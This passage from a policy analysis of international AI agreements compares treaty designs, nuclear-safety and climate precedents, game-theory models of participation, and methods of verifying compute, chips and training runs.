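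Villalobos and Maas reply that negotiators can design the convention differently, and they favour a hybrid with precise duties from the start wherever governments already agree and general duties elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left who pays for damage to a later protocol. An AI convention could have a body checking compliance with the precise duties as soon as the treaty took effect. The convention could also list protocols that governments must negotiate by set deadlines, and give countries that comply better access to one another's markets.

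The hybrid is a good answer if governments agree on something important. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibitions as common ground, including one on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so this prohibition would be very controversial. Common testing methods and a duty to report serious incidents look more realistic.

Deadlines are less convincing, because a treaty that obliges governments to negotiate cannot make them agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads.

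### An "AI Paris Agreement" and a UN platform

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister and World Bank general counsel, proposed another combination in 2026. In an article in Pearls and Irritations, she calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" that joins the flexibility of climate diplomacy to the discipline of nuclear control. She borrows the climate agreement's voluntary commitments, which governments regularly update under pressure from one another, and the lesson from nuclear treaties that testing, limits and verification have to make up for a lack of trust.

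Her proposal goes well beyond the climate agreement. It includes common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and protection of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Independent testers would examine any system that posed risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making. Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen each part, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

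Most of these are common rules, so the proposal resembles Paris mainly in its regular renewal. The article doesn't explain which commitments governments would write for themselves, who would choose the testers or what the consequences would be. The combination would also be hard to achieve. Many governments accepted the climate agreement's reviews because nobody could punish them for missing a target. If a weak AI pledge could lead to penalties, governments would have a reason to pledge only what they were sure to do, or to stay out. Including military systems, as Palacio does, would make it even harder to persuade Washington and Beijing.

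Negotiators could limit this problem by attaching penalties only to the common duties. A government might face penalties for hiding a serious incident but not for missing its own target for training more safety inspectors. Palacio's article doesn't make this distinction, but her proposal would probably need it.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour from a Chinese starting point. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Villalobos were also among the twelve people who co-wrote the certification proposal. The designs are therefore less independent than they look, but their agreement shows that some Chinese and Western experts can support the same basic arrangement.

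Under the World Internet Conference's plan, national governments would be mainly responsible for laws, testing and certification of high-risk systems. A UN platform mandated by the General Assembly would coordinate them, set standards and have some oversight powers. It would regularly assess how well countries kept their commitments and publish the results. Conventions would gradually introduce binding duties. The plan also recommends that the major economies recognise one another's test results in high-risk areas, so that developers would not have to repeat a test in every market. Countries with leading developers would bear more of the responsibility for assessing frontier models.

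The case for using the UN is that most countries have had no say so far. The report cites a UN count showing that only seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven of the main recent AI initiatives, while 118 had taken part in none.

The World Internet Conference report differs most sharply from Trager and colleagues on penalties. Trager and colleagues would cut uncertified countries off from chips. The Chinese-led report criticises export controls and exclusive "small cliques", and relies mainly on damage to a country's reputation. It calls for a way to stop dangerous research or halt a deployment in an emergency, but does not explain who would give the order or what would happen if the government concerned refused. Secrecy would also make mutual recognition difficult, because Washington would want to see how a Chinese institute had tested a Chinese model before accepting the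 result.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The World Internet Conference wants its platform to borrow peer review from nuclear safety, where governments have tried a mixed design for thirty years. Governments negotiated the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It took effect in 1996, after receiving the required 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries where at least one reactor had operated. During the drafting, most governments wanted general principles and no international enforcement. A few governments without reactors, but with neighbours that had them, preferred binding technical standards.

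The majority got its way, and the convention contains principles rather than technical standards, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by the US Congress's auditors. Each country must have nuclear safety laws and an independent regulator, consider safety in the siting, design and operation of reactors, prepare and test emergency plans, and report on what it has done. Every three years the parties meet in Vienna, divide into six groups and question one another in private about the reports. The six countries with the most reactors always go into different groups. The convention has no sanctions, and an earlier study, GAO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, describes the national reports as self-assessments that rely on peer pressure for their effect.

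By 2010 every country with a working civilian reactor had joined the convention. The GAO surveyed 64 parties about it, and 32 completed the survey. Most said it had strengthened safety, and they particularly valued the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to write the report. But half said the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful, because nobody could tell from the reports how much progress a country was making. The number of countries publishing their reports on the IAEA's website had also fallen since 2005.

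The GAO study is evidence of what governments thought of the reviews, not of whether reactors became safer. Many of the officials who answered were judging a process they took part in. Safety in the former Soviet bloc, the convention's main target, probably improved, but the United States and others also spent $1.9 billion making Soviet-designed reactors safer. The study doesn't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the money.

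The parties to the convention had completed four rounds of review when an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. The convention requires governments to keep the regulation and promotion of nuclear power effectively separate, but in Japan, one of the six countries with the most reactors, the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The reviews had not fixed this, and Japan did not create an independent regulator until 2012. A similar concern applies to AI because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.

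In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a firmer rule. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the amendment would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding long-term contamination beyond the site. Governments would also have had to apply those aims when looking for improvements to existing plants. The amendment was still a mixed design, since it set a common objective and left the engineering to each country.

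Two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the amendment, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Swissinfo reported that the United States generated the most nuclear power of any country and Russia exported the most reactors. The two worked together on this even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought their relations to a post-Cold War low. Opponents argued that the change would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, warned that a split would create a two-tier system.

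In February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It has no legal force, but it contains much of what Switzerland wanted. New plants are to be designed to prevent accidents and avoid serious contamination. Operators of existing plants are to make safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". National rules are to take the IAEA's safety standards into account. The parties also agreed to report on these principles and to review one another's technical criteria at their next meeting, which gave reviewers more specific questions to ask.

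The Swiss seem to have been unsure how to describe the result. Hans Wanner, the country's chief nuclear safety official, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that without the major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved". In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his own agency, ENSI, he called the outcome "a success for nuclear safety worldwide".

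Both views are defensible. The Declaration applied to all 77 parties immediately, while an amendment might have waited years for ratification and left out the two countries that mattered most. But the Declaration let each government decide which improvements were practicable. Upgrading an old reactor is expensive, and a government that did little could expect hard questions in Vienna but no penalty.

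The precedent supports the argument that broad duties and peer review can bring every country that matters into an AI agreement. It gives much less reason to expect that those duties can be made precise later, since the countries with the largest nuclear industries blocked even a general design objective four years after a major accident. Reactors are also far easier to review than frontier models, because they stay in one place, take years to build and change slowly enough to be reviewed at a meeting every three years.

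A vote might have changed the outcome for the Swiss amendment. The parties could have held one, but they had decided to proceed by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to block the amendment. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for everyone. An AI convention could include a similar power for its testing standards, but the United States and China would have to accept at the outset that other countries might one day outvote them.

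## Whether self-set pledges lead to weaker action

The United States and Russia could stop the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety because no government has to accept a treaty it dislikes. Any strict agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. Governments that write their own pledges may promise little more than they already do, but a demanding common rule may lead the governments that matter most to stay out. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mainly for climate change, where governments have now tried both methods.

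### Why demanding agreements lose members

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each member stays only while it is worthwhile. He found that such treaties can add little when many countries share a resource.

Imagine ten identical countries. Each can put in one unit of effort, for example by forcing its AI developers to test their models thoroughly. That effort gives every country, including the one making it, a benefit worth 0.3 units. A country acting alone would put in 1 and get back 0.3, so none acts. If all ten act, each puts in 1 and gets back 3, for a net gain of 2.

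| Members of the agreement | Gain to each member | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0, because the other three would stop |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2, because the other four would continue |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7, because the other nine would continue |

The stable agreement has four members. None of them leaves, because losing one member would end the agreement. With five members, any one of them would do better by leaving and benefiting from the efforts of the other four. Under the stable agreement, the ten countries gain 8 in total instead of the 20 they could have had. The six countries outside it do best, gaining 1.2 each without contributing anything.

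The members of a ten-country agreement could try to prevent this by threatening to stop altogether if anyone left. But if a country did leave, the other nine would still gain 1.7 each by continuing, so the threat is hard to believe. One of Barrett's models rules out threats that countries would not want to carry out by letting them meet repeatedly and renegotiate.

A larger benefit from effort doesn't help much. If each unit of effort gave every country 0.6, two countries would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and a third would prefer to stay out. The ten countries together would then gain 10 out of a possible 50, a smaller share than before.

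A country that leaves saves the cost of 1 and loses the 0.3 it got from its own effort, for a net gain of 0.7. Any penalty for leaving above 0.7 would therefore keep all ten in. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in roughly this way. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty needs to enforce participation as well as compliance. However, he worried that strong trade restrictions would lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements.

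The example doesn't show that self-set pledges work better than strict common rules, though people often use it to argue against such rules. All ten countries would join an agreement that let them pledge nothing, so  getting every country to join doesn't show that an agreement works.

### Changing the example to fit AI

Only a few countries have frontier developers. Suppose that two of the ten do, and that the other eight can make no useful effort. If each unit of effort gives every country a benefit of 0.3, the two would each receive 0.6 at a cost of 1, so they would not act, even though the ten countries together would gain 4 if they did. The other eight could pay them to act, since the eight would receive a total of 4.8 and the two would lose a total of only 0.8, but each of the eight would prefer the others to pay.

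If the two frontier countries each received 0.6 per unit, perhaps because they had more people and businesses exposed to the danger, they would gain 0.2 each by acting together. Neither could leave without ending the agreement, so any agreement would include both. Having few frontier countries therefore makes agreement easier only if those countries have enough at stake. It also makes a long list of signatories less impressive, because the other eight countries' promises to test frontier models would change nothing, although they could contribute money, markets or chips.

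Safety may also depend on the least careful country. Suppose each of the ten countries receives 3 if all of them act and nothing if any does not. A country that expects the other nine to act then gains 2 by joining them and nothing by staying out. It has no incentive to leave the work to others, so an agreement of all ten is stable.

Doing nothing is also stable, because a country that acts without the others loses 1 and gains nothing. Each country therefore needs to be confident that the rest will act. If a country thinks each of the other nine will independently act with probability p, acting is worthwhile only when 3 × p⁹ is more than 1, which requires p to be above about 89%. With two countries, p would only need to be above about 33%.

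In the least-careful-country version of the example, when governments set their own pledges, the lowest pledge determines how safe everyone is. Anything a more careful government does beyond that is wasted, as its officials would soon notice. A strict rule would also be worth nothing if only nine of the ten countries followed it, while a modest rule that all ten followed would do some good. This version therefore supports a common minimum that every frontier country will accept, even if it is quite low.

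Real AI risk probably lies somewhere between the two versions, since one country's caution still helps a little when another is reckless.

Neither version includes the advantage of getting ahead of a rival. If a country could gain 2.5 in commercial or military power by skipping the tests while everyone else did them, it would give up the 2 it gets from cooperation. The agreement would then fail even though all its members wanted to be safe. MIRI's researchers and the sceptics of arms control disagree mainly about how large this gain is.

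Even the original agreement of four may not survive if governments cannot observe one another's safety measures. It is stable because, if one member left, the other three would see this and stop their own efforts. A member that secretly stopped while the others carried on would get 0.9 instead of 0.2.

### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol gave each of 37 countries its own emissions target, so it was not a pure case of common rules, but no government could choose its target alone. The countries had to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels during the first period, from 2008 to 2012.

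Joint bargaining produced more ambitious promises in at least one case. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) quotes two legal scholars who concluded that the United States accepted a much stronger target in the Kyoto Protocol, a 7% cut in emissions, than it had wanted. But the United States never ratified the protocol. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) traces the American backlash to the exemption for developing countries, which left China free to expand its economy with coal while American companies faced limits.

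Canada did ratify, with a target of a 6% cut, but its emissions rose well above their 1990 level. Under the protocol's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, and the penalty could not apply to a country that was no longer a party. Harstad notes that seven of the protocol's original signatories declined to contribute to its second period.

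The countries that stayed in Kyoto did not necessarily do much. Barrett considered the limits too generous. Russia's target, for instance, allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced its emissions far below that. Kyoto lost important members, and its negotiators had also made some targets very easy to meet.

### Harstad's model of Kyoto and Paris

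Harstad built a mathematical model to explain why governments replaced Kyoto's joint bargaining with the Paris Agreement's pledges. In joint bargaining, each country makes concessions in return for the others' concessions, so it takes full account of the benefit to them when setting its target. When countries write their own pledges, each gives the others' interests less weight.

In Harstad's model, if the same countries take part either way, self-set pledges lead to smaller emissions cuts, less investment in renewable energy and lower welfare for everyone. Critics of the Paris Agreement expected this. The result reverses when countries can choose whether to join. More countries take part because self-set pledges are less demanding, and their combined cuts are larger.

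A simpler version without the investment shows how this can happen. Each unit of effort gives every country a benefit of 1, and q units cost q²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country on its own makes one unit of effort, because further effort would cost it more than it gained. In an agreement with k members, each member gives the others' benefits a weight of w, where 1 means they count as much as its own. It therefore makes w(k − 1) extra units of effort.

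A member that leaves gains (w(k − 1))²/2 by no longer making that extra effort. But it loses w(k − 1), because each of the k − 1 remaining members reduces its effort by w. A member therefore stays as long as w(k − 1) is no more than 2. The agreement can grow until each member is making two extra units of effort, which allows many more members if w is small.

| | Full weight on others (w = 1) | Quarter weight on others (w = ¼) |
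|---|---|---|
| Ten possible members: how many join | 3 | 9 |
| Ten possible members: total extra effort | 6 | 18 |
| Two possible members: how many join | 2 | 2 |
| Two possible members: total extra effort | 2 | 0.5 |

The shallow agreement produces three times as much extra effort as the deep one when there are ten possible members. With only two, both countries would join either agreement, and the shallow one produces a quarter as much as the deep one.

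In Harstad's full model, countries similarly prefer pledges if the number of possible members is large, or if few countries would join regardless of the method. He thinks both changes happened between Kyoto and Paris, as emerging economies became more important to the climate and some of Kyoto's original members lost interest.

He designed the model to fit five known facts about the two treaties, so its good fit is not an independent test. Other economists have reached a different conclusion from similar assumptions. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) found that in many economies, some countries are better off and none are worse off with a small Kyoto-style group than with a large Paris-style one.

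Harstad's condition favours joint bargaining on AI in one respect, because few possible members matter. But it also favours pledges, because neither the United States nor China is certain to join a demanding agreement. The choice depends largely on whether the two governments would refuse a stricter deal or are just hoping for an easier one.

### An experiment with pledges and grades

Shortly before the Paris conference, Barrett (2015) wrote that reviewing countries' pledges is "cheap talk" in game theory, meaning that it should not change what those countries do, but that people in experiments do respond to social feedback. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the effect of review on 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for money in groups of five.

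Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each, fifteen red chips worth €1 each and, in most groups, a separate fund of €19. Every chip a player gave up paid €0.05 to each of the five players. If a group gave up 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the chance of loss without giving up red ones. With the €19 fund, each player would end with €24 if everyone gave up everything and €14.50 if nobody gave up anything.

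Players first proposed a target for their group, and the middle proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips, and after that they gave up chips in two rounds. The targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see all the numbers. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, the scale German schools use. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end.

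Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. In every version, players on average pledged less than the target required and gave less than they had pledged. The biggest improvement came when players knew the grades would arrive at the end. These players gave 19% more chips than players without grades, and their average chance of losing the €20 was 62%, compared with 84%. If grading had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. When players gave grades earlier, the effect on contributions was too small to distinguish from chance.

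A few free riders did a lot of damage to their groups. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider among them, while the six least successful averaged 1.66 each. Once the other players saw this, they gave less in the second round. An AI agreement that depended on two or three governments might fail in the same way.

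The students could see exactly what everyone had given, and one red chip was the same as another. Governments reviewing AI pledges would have neither advantage. A government could announce an impressive testing programme, receive praise for it, and do much less without anyone noticing. Diplomats may also care more or less about criticism than students do. Other laboratory experiments have found larger benefits from pledge and review, while one found that groups cooperate more when they negotiate a single commitment for everyone.

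Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation. They recommended adding other measures to it instead of abandoning it.

### What the Paris pledges have achieved

Governments under the Paris Agreement have behaved rather like the students. Together they chose an ambitious goal, to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, but they pledged less than it required and have so far adopted policies that fall short even of their pledges. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments deliver their latest pledges in full and 2.8°C under current policies, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

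The new pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Returning warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after exceeding it, would take a 45% cut. Even a good chance of staying below 2°C would take a 24% cut, according to the report's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The UN's climate secretariat reached a lower figure using a different starting year. It found that the pledges of 154 countries, which produce 71% of global emissions, would put emissions in 2035 only 6% below their 2019 level. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the cut would reach 9% if governments also met their conditional targets.

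Supporters of the Paris Agreement rely on each round of pledges being stronger than the last, so the round for 2035 is the more important test. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, found that this round had not meaningfully improved the outlook. If governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035, warming would still reach 2.6°C, the same as in the previous assessment. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) compared the new pledges with those for 2030 and reached a similar conclusion.

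A pledge can look stronger without requiring faster action. If a country that promised to cut its emissions by 30% over ten years now promises 45% over fifteen, the target is larger but the average pace is the same. Similarly, a government might promise to test AI systems for six dangerous capabilities instead of four, while its testers spend less time on each one.

Governments can also choose the standard by which others judge them. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, compared climate pledges with several ways of dividing the necessary emissions cuts among countries. Only five pledges fitted any of the divisions for 1.5°C, while almost all fitted at least one for 2°C. Yet the pledges together do not keep warming below 2°C, because nearly every government can find a formula under which its own contribution is fair and other countries have to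 do more.

Many pledges were also late, although submitting one is among the treaty's few binding duties. Dunne's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) reported that only 13 of the 195 parties had published a new pledge by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions. Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World’s Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) counted 64 submissions by the end of September, and Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) counted 113 by 9 November. A year later the total had reached 163, according to a negotiating draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). A government that submits its pledge after the others can see what they promised and leaves them little time to object to its own.

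At the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the hosts proposed a draft pact that would have asked governments to revisit and strengthen their pledges before the next global stocktake. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the draft lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Other decisions passed, but governments that wanted stronger action could not require it of the rest.

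### What governments would have done without Paris

Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, defended the agreement on 3 December in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026). He said that the world would be heading for "well over 4C" of warming without UN climate cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if governments keep their current pledges. On this view, the agreement has achieved a great deal even though it has missed its goal.

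The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. A UNEP statement in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* put the projections at the time of the Paris Agreement at 3–3.5°C. From there, they have fallen by 0.4 to 0.9°C, much less than in Stiell's figures. Changes in method can also affect the projections. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put warming under the pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, down from 2.5–2.8°C a year earlier, but attributed some of the fall to updated methods.

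Neither starting point shows how much of the fall the agreement caused. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and 0.8% a year after that. In the same period, countries built solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Many would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty, but the treaty may have encouraged some of the policies and investment that made them cheap. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments may have adopted those policies without Paris. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

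The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare Paris with Kyoto. Defenders of Paris can fairly say that a treaty binding 37 countries could do little about rising emissions in most of the world. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. A shallow agreement that slowed emissions growth in those 124 countries could easily have done more good than a strict one that covered only countries already making cuts, but it is much harder to show that Paris did slow that growth.

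Wide participation is not guaranteed either, as the American withdrawal from Paris shows. UNEP estimated that it would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

The weak renewal of the Paris pledges is probably the most useful warning for AI. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions, scientists agree on what causes warming, and voters and campaigners have pressed governments about it for decades. If reviews every five years strengthen pledges only slightly under those conditions, there is little reason to expect much more from reviews of AI testing, which outsiders can barely see.

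A government has more self-interest in controlling AI than in cutting emissions, since most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to foreigners, and much of it arrives decades later. For some AI safety measures, such as stopping a model from helping terrorists at home, the country's own benefit may exceed the cost. Governments would then act alone, as though their own share in the ten-country example were more than 1. The climate record is weak evidence of how well pledge and review would work for these measures.

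The argument for wide participation is weaker for AI than for climate. Perlo points out that India, Russia and Brazil account for a larger share of greenhouse gas emissions than they are likely to of advanced AI. A climate agreement gains from each new member that cuts its emissions, but the case for shallow commitments on AI would have to rest on what the United States and China would accept.

Perlo also notes that the dispute over China's exemption from Kyoto never involved a security rivalry as intense as the one over AI. A country can burn less coal without letting a rival's army overtake its own. Both climate agreements therefore look too optimistic as models for AI. Governments might write cautious pledges to protect their position, and might leave a strict treaty sooner than Canada left Kyoto.

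AI safety pledges would also lack the starting point that climate pledges have, because no comparable record exists of how thoroughly each country's AI developers tested their models in 2025 or 2026. Governments measured their climate pledges from different years, with the EU using 1990 for its first Paris pledge and the United States using 2005, but analysts could convert the pledges into tonnes. Negotiators could ask governments to publish their current testing practices before making pledges, though a government would then have a reason to make its present standards look worse than they are.

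## What outsiders can verify about AI development

Governments need evidence as much to compare one another's pledges as to enforce a common rule. How much they can get depends on what the commitment covers. A company would struggle to hide a data centre the size of several football pitches, but it could skip a safety test without leaving any sign outside the building.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. A government can use satellites and spies without another country's consent, but it needs that consent to send inspectors. Some methods also require rules about advanced chips. The table applies a similar division to six kinds of commitment.

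| What the commitment covers | What outsiders can see remotely | What they can check with access | What no current method shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Large sites; the owners of most chips | How many chips a site holds, and whether any have left | That no small or well-hidden site exists |
| Size of a training run | Whether a known site is big enough | Whether records, power readings and re-run samples fit the declared run | That many small sites did not share a secret run |
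| A model's capabilities | How a released model answers | How an unreleased model scores, with its safeguards off | That the model has no dangerous ability the testers missed |
| Safeguards | Whether a released model refuses particular requests | Whether the filters are running, and on which traffic | That nobody will find a way round them |
| Internal use before release | Almost nothing | Which models ran on monitored chips | That nobody used a model on a small scale |
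| Staff practice and research | Publications, job advertisements, leaks | What staff say in interviews and what internal documents show | What people know and have not written down |

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Outsiders have the most evidence when they check compliance with rules about hardware. New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could also track existing chips. Each government would declare its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample, and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Owners would report every sale to a central register. All of this is technically possible now, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their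 data centres.

Outsiders could also check a chip's location remotely. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use it to make a different chip answer instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government, and expect secure ones to take at least two years.

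Neither method finds chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding these chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. But Epoch AI has found the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

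Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or big water-cooled units, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could disguise the cooling.

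It is hard to identify a data centre from electricity records, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. An investigator would also need the power company's help to get the records.

Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit governments want to enforce. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft agreement, a cluster of that size would take about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's order, but little more than a day to pass the draft's own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The draft also limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s, which is more than 600 times smaller than satellites can reliably find.

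Governments could practise some of these checks without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to enforce American export controls, such as inspecting data centres by video and checking whether a buyer's stated use for the chips fits its business. The same methods could later support an agreement on AI safety.

### The size of a training run

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to work out what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains a method called compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The developer declares every large job its chips have done, and inspectors re-run random pieces of those jobs to check that they happened. Inspectors then use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and compare that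 estimate with the work declared.

Suppose inspectors audit 10,000 H100 chips, which can run for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and can account for 6.9 million of those hours. The missing 4% would be enough to train one model with about 10^24 FLOP, but only 1% of the computation for a model at 10^26. The audit could therefore enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP quite well, but could hardly enforce one of 10^24.

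Inspectors who re-run a job usually have to accept an approximate match, because computers round numbers and small differences build up. A cheating developer could use this tolerance to hide some other work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can often demand an exact match when checking a model's answers. If the developer records the right details, another computer, even one with a different type of Nvidia chip, can reproduce the answers exactly, so any mismatch is evidence of cheating.

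*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company divides the training into blocks and records a digital fingerprint of the training state at the start and end of each block. The checker picks some blocks, repeats them inside secure hardware and compares the results. The method tolerates small rounding differences, so it works on ordinary equipment.

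Inspectors also need records that the developer cannot rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence of what the chips were used for. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

Cryptographers have a more ambitious solution, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it ran a particular program correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the data. But producing it takes far more computation than the original job, and a proof covering a whole frontier training run is a long way off. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) analyses this overhead for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven problems that engineers must solve before the technique is practical.

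A developer could also split a secret training run among many small sites. As one response, Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions, which takes little data transfer, but could not efficiently exchange the huge updates that training requires. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but would not need to see any code.

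### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a complete system. Inspectors must establish that the declared jobs happened, that those jobs followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other substantial computing, and that no large undeclared data centres exist. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so even a perfect audit of declared sites gives little assurance if nobody is looking for secret ones.

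Their proposal has six "layers", each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the models, code and data they used | The maker may be untrustworthy, and many flaws are impossible to fix later |
| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside each chip |
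| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared jobs | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

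Each layer of verification can also catch evasion that another misses. A government might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do that, and one of their engineers might reveal the project.

The three layers that depend on people could start fairly soon. The technical layers are much less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that a government could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Chip security has a poor record. In 2024 alone, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies from itself and its competitor AMD. If inspectors decided they could not trust existing chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors would be cheaper, but a precise system might need one for every chip, or millions in total.

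One compromise is to put a small, secure processor beside each existing chip. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips it connects to. A sealed case around both would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open the case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version, which only proves a chip's location, would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. Governments may worry that a device that can disable chips used to break the rules could also disable them during a crisis. The designers would address this by requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

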